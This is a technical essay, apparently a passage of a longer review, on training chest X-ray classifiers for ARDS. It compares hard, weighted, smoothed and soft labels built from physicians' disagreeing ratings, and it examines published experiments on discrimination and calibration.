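### Hard, weighted and soft labels compared

Developers could also keep a hard label for this X-ray and give it less weight. The formula that Sabeti and colleagues used gives it a weight of 0.4. A lower weight and a soft label both reduce the influence of a doubtful case, but they have different effects on the model.

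Weighting a hard label and using a soft label give different gradients. With a hard label of 1, the negative gradient with respect to the logit is $1 - p$, which the weight reduces to $0.4(1-p)$. With a soft label of 0.57, the negative gradient is $0.57 - p$. A positive number in the table means that training raises the prediction.

| Current prediction | Hard label of 1 | Hard label with weight 0.4 | Soft label of 0.57 |
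|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.28 | +0.27 |
| 0.57 | +0.43 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.33 |

When the model predicts 0.30, the weighted label and the soft label have almost the same effect. But the weighted label always moves the prediction towards 1, only more slowly, while the soft label moves it towards 0.57, whether it starts above or below that value.

A weighted label can still lead to moderate predictions when similar X-rays have different labels. Suppose ten equivocal X-rays look the same to the network, and the 4.5 rule labels six positive and four negative. If all ten have the same weight, the weight cancels out and the best prediction is 0.6. The weight matters when the network can't fit both the equivocal X-rays and the clear ones well, because it makes the network prioritize fitting the clear ones.

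Soft labels are also easy to use in software that accepts only hard labels and weights. The developer enters the X-ray twice, once as positive with a weight of 0.57 and once as negative with a weight of 0.43. The two weighted losses add up to the soft-label loss.

Label smoothing produces labels that look like soft labels but have nothing to do with the physicians' opinions. It is a standard technique for making networks less overconfident. If there are $K$ possible answers and $y$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, the smoothed label is

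$$y_s = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With two answers and $\alpha = 0.1$, every 1 becomes 0.95 and every 0 becomes 0.05. An X-ray that all three physicians rated 8 gets a label of 0.95, and so does the X-ray rated 6, 5 and 4. To lower the second label to 0.57, the developer would have to raise $\alpha$ to about 0.86, and then the unanimous X-ray would get 0.57 too. Smoothing can make a network less confident overall, but it gives the network no information about which X-rays are doubtful.

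### The Emory experiment

Researchers tried using uncertain labels for chest X-rays before anyone did so for ARDS. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays, some with labels marked as uncertain, and compared several ways of training on those labels. The best method varied by finding. However, software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so an uncertain label usually reflected one radiologist's wording rather than disagreement among several.

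In *Uncertainty-Aware Convolutional Neural Network for Identifying Bilateral Opacities on Chest X-rays*, Arora, Davis and colleagues (2023) had three physicians with critical care experience label each of about 7,800 X-rays without seeing one another's answers. The X-rays came from 663 patients with sepsis in intensive care at Emory University Hospital. The physicians looked for haze in both lungs, which is only one of the criteria for ARDS, and could call an image equivocal if they couldn't interpret it with certainty.

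If two physicians gave the same label, it became the label for the X-ray. If all three gave different labels, the X-ray counted as equivocal. The rule for positives is not entirely clear, because the paper also mentions agreement by all three. Of the X-rays, 54% were positive, 23% were negative and 23% were equivocal.

Arora and colleagues then compared counting the equivocal X-rays as negative, leaving them out, and making "equivocal" a third class. They tried each approach with ordinary cross-entropy and with focal loss, a version that gives less weight to cases the network already gets right. At the setting they used, a case on which the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual loss.

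They also tried what they call probability targets for the three-answer network. Clear X-rays kept their hard labels, while equivocal X-rays had targets of 0.5 for "absent", 0.5 for "present" and 1 for "equivocal".

To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into ten groups by confidence and reported the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group.

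| Equivocal X-rays | Loss | AUROC for haze in both lungs | Maximum calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as negative | Cross-entropy | 0.819 | 0.424 |
| Counted as negative | Focal | 0.825 | 0.385 |
| Left out | Cross-entropy | 0.884 | 0.479 |
| Left out | Focal | 0.875 | 0.318 |
| Third answer | Cross-entropy | 0.790 | 0.408 |
| Third answer | Focal | 0.810 | 0.240 |
| Third answer | Cross-entropy with probability targets | 0.828 | 0.150 |

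Leaving out the equivocal X-rays gave the highest AUROC, but it also removed the hardest images from the test, and Arora and colleagues sensibly excluded those results from their main comparison. Among the remaining networks, the one with probability targets had the highest AUROC. Its lead over the best two-answer network was 0.003, which is negligible given the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC of 0.803 to 0.853.

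The improvement in calibration looks much larger, but its reliability is hard to judge. The maximum error depends on a single group of predictions, which may contain few images, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for it. The fairest comparison is between networks with the same three possible answers, since a network with two faces a different task. In that comparison, the error fell from 0.408 to 0.150.

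The paper also reports a large gain in the area under the precision–recall curve, from 0.57 for the best two-answer network to 0.87. The lower figure is probably wrong, because a network that ranked images at random would score about 0.54, the share of positives in the full dataset, and a network with an AUROC of 0.825 should score much higher.

The researchers tested the network trained on probability targets on another 1,639 X-rays from a public collection, and its AUROC was again about 0.83. They did not test the other versions there, so the result supports the network in general but not the choice of targets.

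### What the equivocal target teaches the network

The target of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 adds up to 2. The network can never match it because its softmax turns three logits, one for each answer, into probabilities that add up to 1.

To find out what it learns instead, let $t_k$ be the target for answer $k$, $p_k$ the predicted probability and $T$ the sum of the targets. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the logit for answer $k$ is

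$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = T p_k - t_k = T\left(p_k - \frac{t_k}{T}\right).$$

The loss is lowest when each $p_k$ equals $t_k/T$. For the equivocal target, $T$ is 2, so the best prediction is 0.25 for "absent", 0.25 for "present" and 0.5 for "equivocal". The gradient is twice as large as for a target that sums to 1, so each equivocal X-ray gets twice the weight in training.

This makes some sense, because the probability target trains the network to give "present" and "absent" equal probabilities, whereas a hard label for "equivocal" would only push both down. If a doctor wanted a plain yes-or-no probability, the network's 0.25 and 0.25 would convert to a 0.5 probability of "present", the same value that a soft label of 0.5 would have trained it to give.

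However, the network also learns never to be more than 50% confident that an image is equivocal. If it recognised some images that the physicians would always call equivocal, it would give that answer with 50% confidence and be right every time, which is a calibration gap of 0.5. The reported maximum gap of 0.150 suggests that the network seldom recognised such images so clearly, or that the program handled the targets differently from the paper's description.

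The double weight makes it hard to tell why the probability targets helped. Arora and colleagues also resampled the training images to balance the three classes. If the classes were about equally common after that, the equivocal X-rays would have made up about half the total weight in the loss. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra weight rather than from the probability targets.

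A fairer test would compare the published target with a soft target of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and with a hard "equivocal" label given double weight. It would also include label smoothing, which the researchers list among the losses they tried but leave out of their results. Without those results, we can't tell whether softening every label equally would have improved calibration just as much.

The experiment is also only a partial test of the third view, because Arora and colleagues collapsed the three opinions on each X-ray into one label before softening any labels. An X-ray with two votes for "present" and one for "equivocal" would have got a hard label under the two-vote rule. Every equivocal X-ray got the same target, whichever way its physicians leaned.

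### Which labels the Michigan network learned from

Researchers give conflicting descriptions of the 2021 ARDS network's training labels. Arora and colleagues write that Sjoding and colleagues used an approach similar to Reamaroon's, in which each label has a confidence score. Gao and colleagues write that the training labels relied only on "mean-aggregated values", which might mean the averages themselves or yes-or-no labels based on them.

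The original article gives a different account, in which a two-class latent class model (a kind of hidden-truth model) combined the physicians' ratings and determined each X-ray's label. This account appears in the description of the test images, but the article also counts 2,665 of the 8,072 training X-rays as consistent with ARDS, so each training image must have had a yes-or-no status at some point. The main text doesn't specify whether the network was trained on that status or on the probabilities behind it. *Deep learning model performance for identifying pediatric acute respiratory distress syndrome* (Kohne, Farzaneh and colleagues, 2024), which Sjoding also co-authored, says only that the labels came from multiple clinicians' evaluations.

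The network most likely learned from hard labels that a hidden-truth model had produced. Either way, the study is not evidence for soft labels, because it did not compare different kinds of label. Sjoding and colleagues trained seven versions of the network, which differed in how much of it they had trained beforehand on other X-rays and how much they retrained for ARDS.

Their results are still relevant, because the network's predictions followed the spread of opinion. At least six physicians reviewed each of 413 test X-rays. The network's median prediction was 11% for the 155 images on which all of them rejected ARDS, and 91% for the 27 on which they all saw it. When the physicians were divided, the network tended to give intermediate probabilities. It also did so for X-rays from a Pennsylvania hospital when a physician there had marked them as equivocal.

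If the labels were hard, we would expect this from the argument about averages, because similar X-rays had different labels and the network learned to predict a value in between. The researchers also adjusted its outputs afterwards with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's scores into better-calibrated probabilities.

Kohne and colleagues found a similar gradient when they applied the network to 328 X-rays from children. The median prediction was 17% for images with no haze, 28% for haze in one lung and 47% for haze in both. They suggest that the output may rise with the total area of haze.

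Hard labels therefore don't always lead to all-or-nothing predictions. Soft labels may help most in small datasets, which have too few similar X-rays for the network to learn the average label from hard labels alone.

### Few raters and unreliable confidence

Vote shares are imprecise when there are only a few votes. If 70% of all qualified physicians would call an X-ray positive, a panel of three can produce a vote share of 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, but never 0.7. There is a 37% chance that all three will agree, in which case the soft label is the same as a hard one. With two physicians, the chance is 58%. The standard error of a vote share is

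$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{k}},$$

which is 0.26 for three physicians when $q$ is 0.7. To reduce it to 0.05, researchers would need 84 physicians for each X-ray. The datasets that Singh and colleagues used had averages of about 7 to 100 annotators per item, while the Michigan X-rays that Gao and colleagues used had two to four.

This imprecision is less harmful than the distortion from a majority vote. Vote shares are right on average, so their errors tend to cancel out over many similar X-rays, while a majority vote shifts the label in the same direction every time. But a large network can memorise individual training labels, including their random errors.

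One remedy is to add a few imaginary votes to each X-ray, split in the same proportion as the votes across all X-rays. If 30% of all votes are positive, a developer could add 0.6 of a positive vote and 1.4 negative votes. Three positive votes out of three would then give a label of 3.6 / 5, or 0.72, while 30 out of 30 would give 0.96. Unlike label smoothing, this softens a label less when more physicians support it.

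Confidence ratings could make up for a shortage of votes if physicians knew when they were likely to be wrong. Farzaneh and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't. On average, the nine physicians rated only 5.6% of X-rays as equivocal, but at least two of them disagreed with the majority on 25% of X-rays. So when these physicians disagreed, they were usually fairly sure of their conflicting readings.

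The ratings did contain some information. Physicians agreed with the majority of their colleagues on 63% of the X-rays they called equivocal, compared with 81% overall. But unlike the network's accuracy, theirs didn't rise steadily with confidence, and Farzaneh and colleagues attributed this mainly to a few of the nine physicians.

One overconfident physician can greatly change a rescaled rating. If two physicians rate an X-ray 4 and a third rates it 8, the average is 5.33 and the soft label is 0.62. Two of the three lean against ARDS, so the vote share would be 0.33. Developers could reduce the problem by checking how often colleagues agree with each physician at each level of confidence and adjusting the ratings to match, but that would require many X-rays with several readings each.

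The choice of physicians affects the labels too. Some diagnose ARDS more readily than others, so a vote share based on two or three of them partly reflects who reviewed the X-ray. If researchers assign physicians at random, these differences average out. If the strictest physicians review all the X-rays from one intensive care unit, the network may learn that ARDS is rare there.

A research group that can collect only 3,000 ratings might therefore do better to train on 3,000 X-rays, each rated by one randomly assigned physician, than on 1,000 X-rays with three ratings each, because the expected target is the same and the network sees a greater variety of patients. But with only one rating per X-ray, the group could not measure how much the physicians disagree, so it would still need several ratings for at least some images.

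## Whether soft labels make better models

Soft labels could improve a model's discrimination (its ability to tell positive cases from negative ones), its calibration, or its performance on data unlike its training data, such as X-rays from another hospital. There is fairly strong evidence that they bring a model's probabilities closer to human opinion. The evidence is mixed for discrimination and limited for unfamiliar data, and most of the evidence overall comes from outside medicine.

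### The CIFAR-10H experiment

The claim that soft labels make better models owes much to *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, a 2019 paper by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues. They took 10,000 tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection in which each image belongs to one of ten categories, such as cat, dog or truck. Online workers made 511,400 judgments about which category the images belonged to, about 51 per image. The share of workers who chose each category became the image's soft label, and the researchers called the new dataset CIFAR-10H.

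They trained eight kinds of neural network on these images, once with the soft labels and once with the original hard labels. Then they tested the networks on other image collections. The least familiar, ImageNet-Far, included animals such as zebras, which the networks had to classify as horses. The table gives averages across the networks.

| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
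|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose only slightly, but it rose for every network and every test collection. Cross-entropy fell much more, because the networks trained on soft labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

However, the hard labels in this comparison were CIFAR-10's original labels, not the majority of the new votes. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) made the stricter comparison in *How many labelers do you have?*, training simple classifiers on either the individual votes or their majority. They saw little difference on the full dataset, because the workers were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. They saw a gap only when they restricted the data to the 441 images on which at most 90% of workers agreed.

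### Robustness to new data

Peterson and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps to explain the gains on unfamiliar images. They first trained each network on 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on the 10,000 relabelled ones with one of several kinds of label:

- the original hard labels
- mixup, which blends pairs of images and blends their hard labels in the same proportion
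- class averages, which give every cat the same soft label, based on how often people confuse cats with other things
- the soft label for each image
- a hard label drawn at random from the image's votes each time the network sees it.

The table shows the cross-entropy of four of the eight networks on 2,000 newly collected images from the same ten categories. Lower is better.

| Labels for fine-tuning | VGG | DenseNet | ResNeXt | PyramidNet |
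|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Mixup | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Class averages | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Soft label for each image | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Randomly drawn votes | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Randomly drawn votes worked at least as well as soft labels, as we would expect if the two have the same average gradient. More surprisingly, soft labels averaged over each class gave most of the benefit in VGG and DenseNet and did better than image-specific labels in PyramidNet. Much of the gain on new images may therefore have come from learning which classes look alike, such as cats and dogs, rather than which photographs are ambiguous. A yes-or-no diagnosis has only two classes, so it has no such pattern of similarities to learn. Class averages would give every positive X-ray one soft label and every negative X-ray another,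 which is close to label smoothing.

The researchers also tested the networks on images with pixels changed slightly to fool them. Soft labels improved accuracy against a simple attack of this kind in five of the eight networks. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft labels.

We can learn little from this about moving a model between hospitals, where the scanners, patients and physicians' habits may all change at once. The Emory researchers tested their network on outside X-rays, but only the version trained on probability targets.

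### Discrimination: corrected labels or softer ones

Collecting new votes to make soft labels can change which diagnosis the label favors. Suppose a hospital recorded that a patient did not have ARDS, but two of three physicians who review the X-ray say that the patient did. The hard label from the records is 0 and the new soft label is 0.67. If a model trained on such soft labels is more accurate, the reason may be that the new labels are on the correct side of 0.5, and hard labels from the majority vote might have worked just as well.

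Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated these effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, using two collections of digit images. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits. For Ambiguous-MNIST, a program created each image by blending two digits, and an existing model supplied the label.

The researchers recruited 480 people to relabel part of each collection, with about six people per image. For each of the ten digits, a person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". In the main version of the soft labels, a "yes" counted as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5. The researchers scaled each person's values to sum to 1, then averaged them across people. For example, someone who answered "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 contributed 0.67 to the 7 and 0.33 to the 1.

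The new votes changed the most popular answer for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones. The researchers trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels. The change in accuracy from original to majority labels shows the effect of correction, and the change from majority to soft labels shows the effect of softness. The table gives these changes in percentage points, measured against the new majority labels and averaged over six training runs.

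| Digits | Network | Correction, unanimous images | Correction, disputed images | Softness, unanimous images | Softness, disputed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | One hidden layer | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Handwritten | Two hidden layers | −0.9 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| Handwritten | LeNet | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Blended | One hidden layer | +14.0 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
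| Blended | Two hidden layers | +9.0 | +0.7 | +7.1 | +6.3 |
| Blended | LeNet | +14.8 | +4.4 | +4.0 | +4.4 |

On the unanimous blended digits, soft labels outperformed the original labels by 16 to 20 points, but more than half of that gain came from correcting the labels rather than softening them. Softening still helped in every row. On the handwritten digits, the gains were small compared with the variation between runs, and they were statistically significant only for the two larger networks on disputed images.

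The same confound could be large in ARDS, because doctors often fail to record the diagnosis. A developer who replaces diagnoses from hospital records with soft labels from a panel will correct many labels as well as soften them.

The experiment also shows that the choice of test labels can change which training labels appear better. On the disputed blended digits, LeNet matched the model-made labels 88% of the time when trained on them and 59% when trained on human soft labels. It matched the new human majority 56% of the time when trained on model-made labels and 65% when trained on human soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that their results will hold in medical imaging.

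Singh and colleagues avoided the confound by making the hard and soft labels from the same votes. On a difficult subset of CIFAR-10H, accuracy was 78.5% with hard labels and 78.1% with soft ones. On a set of requests that people had rated for politeness, accuracy was 52.0% with either kind of label. Soft labels clearly helped only on ChaosNLI, where they raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. ChaosNLI contains 3,113 pairs of sentences, and 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

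Even that gain may depend on the model. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used the same sentences but started from a language model already trained on this kind of task. Accuracy was 76.9% with hard labels and 77.8% with soft ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Soft labels may improve discrimination mainly when a model is weak or has little training data, which would also fit the small networks in the digit experiment. The benefit could still matter in medicine, where many datasets are small, but it is unlikely to be large. In the Emory experiment, the AUROC rose by only 0.003.

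### Calibration to human opinion

The results for calibration are more consistent. Singh and colleagues found that soft labels reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the human votes on all three of their datasets, with an average reduction they calculated as 32%. With soft labels instead of majority labels, LeNet's divergence fell from 1.66 to 0.67 on disputed handwritten digits and stayed at about 0.18 on digits with unanimous votes.

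Any softening of the labels might have the same effect, so Kohli compared soft labels with five strengths of label smoothing, which needs no extra raters. The table includes the strength with the lowest divergence, $\alpha = 0.2$. The third column is the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the human votes. It is high if the model is most uncertain about the items people disagree on most.

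| Training labels | KL divergence from human votes | Correlation with human disagreement | Expected calibration error against the majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.226 | 0.487 | 0.036 |
| Smoothed | 0.175 | 0.483 | 0.077 |
| Soft | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.098 |

Smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement in divergence but none of the improvement in correlation, as expected, since it softens every label equally. A stronger setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, had lower divergence than soft labels on the most disputed third of the items (0.143 against 0.167) but more than twice their divergence on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). Recalibrating all the models afterwards did not close the gap either.

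The soft-label model is trained to minimize KL divergence, so testing it with the same measure gives it an advantage. Kohli therefore repeated the experiment, using labels from 80 of the 100 annotators for training and labels from the other 20 for testing. The soft-label model still had a lower divergence than the best smoothed model (0.171 against 0.212) and a higher correlation (0.577 against 0.417).

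In the last column of the table, by contrast, hard labels do much better. Suppose people split 62%, 25% and 13% over the label for a pair of sentences, and the model predicts exactly those probabilities. If the majority label counts as the truth, the model's top answer is correct but has a confidence of only 62%. Over many such items, the model looks badly underconfident. A developer could therefore use the same model and test items to report that soft labels improved calibration or damaged it, depending on what counts as the truth.

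### How many raters are enough

Kohli tested how many annotators soft labels need by building them from random subsets of the 100 annotators. The table shows how much of the improvement from hard labels to 100-annotator soft labels each subset size achieved.

| Raters per item | Share of the KL improvement | Share of the correlation improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
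| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three raters are enough for most of the gain if the aim is to match human opinion on average. Identifying the cases that divide experts, so that a doctor can look at them again, may take 20 to 50 raters.

Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few votes can estimate, while entropy also depends on the rarer answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kohli found a similar gap on conversations rated as safe or unsafe, and with only two possible answers, one vote share determines both measures. On those conversations, labels from three raters gave 90% of the KL improvement but 62% of the correlation improvement. A simpler reason may be that even rough soft labels make a model less overconfident in general, whereas ranking items by how much they divide people requires fairly accurate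 labels for individual items.

Adding imaginary votes improved the KL divergence but did not significantly improve the correlation. With ten real votes and one imaginary vote split equally among the three answers, the model achieved 99% of the KL improvement.

These thresholds will probably differ for X-rays. Kohli's models also had an advantage that a hospital would lack, because the validation items used to decide when to stop training always had labels from all 100 people. Soft labels based on two to four ratings, as for the Michigan X-rays, might still make a network less overconfident, but they would probably be much less useful for teaching it which X-rays physicians find hard.

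### What theory predicts

Cheng and colleagues worked out mathematically what a model loses when developers replace $m$ individual votes with a majority label. They assume that each rater says "yes" to a case with features $x$ with probability

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}.$$

The direction of the vector $\theta$ determines which cases have a predicted probability above 0.5, so an error in the direction harms classification. The vector's length determines how quickly the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as cases get further from the 0.5 boundary, so an error in the length harms calibration.

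The researchers then asked what happens with a very large number of cases as the number of raters per case grows. The table shows the pattern, leaving out constants.

| Training labels | Is the assumed curve correct? | Variance of the estimated direction | Estimated length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes | Yes | Falls as $1/m$ | Correct |
| Majority label | Yes | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ | Grows as $\sqrt{m}$ |
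| Individual votes | No | Stops falling | Stays roughly constant |
| Majority label | No | Falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ | Grows as $\sqrt{m}$ |

If the curve is correct, going from one rater to nine cuts the variance by a factor of nine with individual votes but only about three with majority labels. This is because a majority label helps locate the boundary only when the vote could have gone either way, and the share of such cases shrinks as the panel grows, to roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ raters. The growing length reflects the same distortion that turns a 70% chance of one physician saying "yes" into a 90% chance that a majority of nine will.

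The lower half of the table shows a reason to use majority labels. If raters don't follow the assumed curve, training on individual votes leaves some error that adding raters cannot remove, while majority labels continue to improve the classification. However, the model trained on majority labels is still overconfident. Cheng and colleagues also show that a model can recover the $1/m$ rate if it learns the raters' curves from the data.

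The theory depends on strong assumptions. The simplest results require normally distributed features, and all of the results require raters to vote independently given the features. Even the version that lets raters follow different curves requires every curve to reach 50% at the same boundary, so raters can differ in how consistent they are but not in how strict they are. Some of the physicians who reviewed the 738 ventilated patients were probably stricter than others.

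The researchers also simulated raters for 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared several ways of combining the votes. Individual votes gave the lowest error, as expected when the simulation matches the assumptions. A classifier trained on the Dawid-Skene model's estimated probabilities made fewer errors than one trained on its most likely labels, so developers who prefer a hidden-truth model may still do better to train on its soft output.

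### Radiology reports that hedge

In medicine, the best-known work on uncertain labels deals with wording such as "possible pneumonia". In 2019, the CheXpert researchers tried five policies for such labels: counting them as positive, counting them as negative, leaving them out, making them a third class, or replacing them with a model's own predictions. According to Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), the choice between positive and negative made no significant difference except for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

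Kreutzer and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, using X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb from a hospital in Aachen. They used GPT-4o to mark 25 to 29 possible findings in each German report as true, false or uncertain. They then trained two versions of the same image network for each body part, one with every uncertain label changed to true and the other with every uncertain label changed to false.

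The average AUROCs for the two versions were 0.80 and 0.81 for the collarbone, 0.80 and 0.80 for the elbow, and 0.76 and 0.78 for the thumb. No difference was statistically significant, either on X-rays from Aachen or on those from a second hospital, in Cologne.

This null result is weak evidence about whether label uncertainty matters, because the two versions had almost identical training labels. GPT-4o marked only 765 labels as uncertain in the training and validation sets. The 5,532 patients had 25 to 29 labels each, so this was about 0.5% of the labels.

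GPT-4o also missed much of the uncertainty. It detected uncertainty in 71 of the 125 Aachen test reports in which the researchers found hedged findings by hand, and in 76 of 113 such reports from Cologne. If it missed a similar share in the training reports, many doubtful findings had the same definite label in both versions, so the comparison could not show their effect.

For the test labels, the researchers used follow-up scans to settle whether each uncertain finding was present or absent, which is better evidence than another opinion on the same X-ray. But some findings were so rare that only a very large difference could have reached significance. For swelling around the collarbone, with 12 positive cases in Aachen, the AUROCs were 0.59 and 0.70, and even that gap could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers say that limited statistical power may explain the lack of a difference.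 They also did not measure calibration, although evidence from other fields would lead us to expect an effect there.

More fundamentally, both versions used hard labels. Whether "possible fracture" was coded as 1 or 0, the network was trained on a certainty that the radiologist did not express. The study did not include a version trained on 0.5 or on a probability that reflected the wording. The Emory and Michigan experiments also did not compare hard and soft labels made from the same votes.

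### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair medical comparison would hold the total number of ratings fixed and test both labelling more X-rays and using more raters for each X-ray. Kohli kept the items the same and varied only the number of raters, so those results don't show which is the better use of a hospital's ratings.

Within each set of ratings, the hard and soft labels should come from the same votes, so that both have the same majority label. As with the Emory experiment, a fair test would also need a version with label smoothing and the same total weight for every X-ray.

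The network and its starting point should be identical too. The training settings are harder to hold constant, because the best learning rate for hard labels may work poorly for soft labels. Singh and colleagues searched the same range of settings for both types of label and used the best combination for each. This is reasonable as long as researchers repeat the training several times and tune both versions equally.

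Finally, the researchers should test every model against the same labels, chosen before they see any results. Follow-up scans or a CT for every patient would show whether soft labels help a network recognise disease. To test whether the network's probabilities match expert opinion, the researchers would need physicians who had not labelled the training images, and enough of them would have to read each test X-ray to measure how their opinions are split.

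## What a predicted probability should match: the disease or the experts

If a model gives a patient a 0.6 probability of ARDS, it could mean that 60% of such patients have ARDS, or that 60% of qualified physicians would diagnose the patient with ARDS. Developers can calibrate a model to either target, but a model that matches one perfectly can be badly wrong about the other.

The difference between predicting a disease and predicting experts' judgments of it is easiest to see when a test can confirm the disease. *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment* (2026) describes a model that judges from CT scans whether nodules, which are small growths in the lung, look malignant. The model was trained on radiologists' ratings, so according to the paper it predicts radiologist-assessed risk and can't confirm whether a patient has cancer. Examining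 the tissue could show how closely the radiologists' ratings match the presence of cancer. ARDS has no equivalent test, so it is less clear what intensive care doctors could be wrong about when they diagnose it.

### How far apart the two targets can be

The targets differ even if physicians make only independent mistakes. The confusion-matrix network described earlier converts the probability of disease, $p$, into the share of physicians who would say "yes", $q$, using their sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$. Solving its formula for $p$ gives the reverse conversion:

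$$p = \frac{q-(1-c)}{s+c-1}.$$

With the sensitivity of 0.727 and specificity of 0.838 used earlier, a 60% probability that a physician diagnoses ARDS corresponds to a 78% probability that the patient has it. If 60% of the patients have ARDS, only about 50% of the physicians' answers will be "yes". A developer who knew the error rates could convert the probability of a "yes" into the probability of ARDS, or the reverse.

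A bias that all the physicians share is harder to correct. In a hypothetical hospital, 300 patients on ventilators have X-rays of three kinds, 100 of each. Every patient also has a CT scan, which establishes whether they have ARDS.

| X-ray | Patients with ARDS on CT | Physicians who say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense haze in both lungs | 90% | 90% |
| Faint haze low in both lungs | 60% | 30% |
| No haze | 5% | 5% |

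These physicians underrate faint haze, much as the Poitiers physicians missed disease confined to the lower lungs. A model trained on their votes would predict 0.3 for the patients with faint haze. It would be perfectly calibrated against the physicians' answers, but it would understate these patients' risk of ARDS by half. If doctors ordered a CT scan only when the prediction was above 0.5, they would miss 60 patients with ARDS in this group.

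Asking more physicians would only make the 30% figure more precise, and taking a majority vote would lower it further. The bias cannot be detected from the votes alone. A model calibrated to the CT scans would correctly predict 0.6, but it would look overconfident by 30 percentage points when checked against the physicians' votes.

### Whether ARDS has a further fact to match

One reply is that experts can't all be wrong about ARDS, because ARDS is whatever meets the criteria that experts wrote. On this view, once we know how qualified physicians would apply the criteria, there is no further fact for a model to match.

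This is probably right for some patients, such as those in Poitiers who had ARDS under one minimum amount of haze but not under a stricter one. For these patients, there may be nothing to know beyond the share of physicians who would call them positive. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of chest X-rays with readers' written reasoning, provides some further support. Agreement between its readers (kappa) was 0.70 for fractures, 0.44 for lung opacities and 0.23 for a catch-all category of abnormalities in the lining of the lung. The researchers concluded that ambiguous definitions caused most of the disagreement in the dataset, but their main evidence is the catch-all category, which is vaguer than most diagnoses.

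But the criteria also refer to findings that are either present or absent. The Berlin definition accepts CT scans, so if a scan shows extensive haze that every physician missed on the X-ray, the physicians were wrong by that definition. The bias in the hypothetical hospital is a mistake of this kind.

Pathologists can look for the tissue damage typical of ARDS at autopsy, but the global definition doesn't require this damage, so its absence would not show that the physicians were wrong. Autopsies also cover only patients who died, so a model calibrated to their results might not suit patients who survive. Autopsy results could be a good target for a model that predicts tissue damage, but tissue damage is a different condition from ARDS as the committees define it.

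Evidence from patients' outcomes is just as hard to interpret. For example, patients with disputed and agreed ARDS had similar mortality in the study of 738, but that doesn't show whether the disputed patients had ARDS. Response to treatment would be more informative. If disputed patients benefited from prone positioning as much as patients with agreed ARDS, doctors would have a good reason to treat both groups alike. Developers could also avoid the question of who has ARDS by calibrating a model directly to death or to treatment benefit.

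The reply therefore holds when the cutoff is vague, but not when experts misread the image. Many developers instead calibrate their models to the majority label, which is neither the disease nor the spread of expert opinion.

### Calibrating to majority labels

Temperature scaling, the correction described earlier for hidden-truth models, is also a common way to calibrate a trained network. It divides every logit by a number $T$, which developers choose using labelled cases held out from training. Predictions become less confident when $T$ is above 1 and more confident when it is below 1.

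Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, argue that majority labels lead to a $T$ that is too low. They measure calibration against the "true label", by which they mean the answer of a randomly chosen rater, so their results are about matching the experts, not the disease.

Their toy experiment uses points on a plane that fall into three clusters. Raters always agree about the two outer clusters. In the middle one, 70% of raters choose one label and 30% choose another, so every point there has the same majority label. The researchers trained a small network and then applied three standard corrections, using majority labels for both steps. One correction, histogram binning, groups predictions by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its group. The table shows the expected calibration error against each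 target.

| Correction | Error against majority labels | Error against the rater distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

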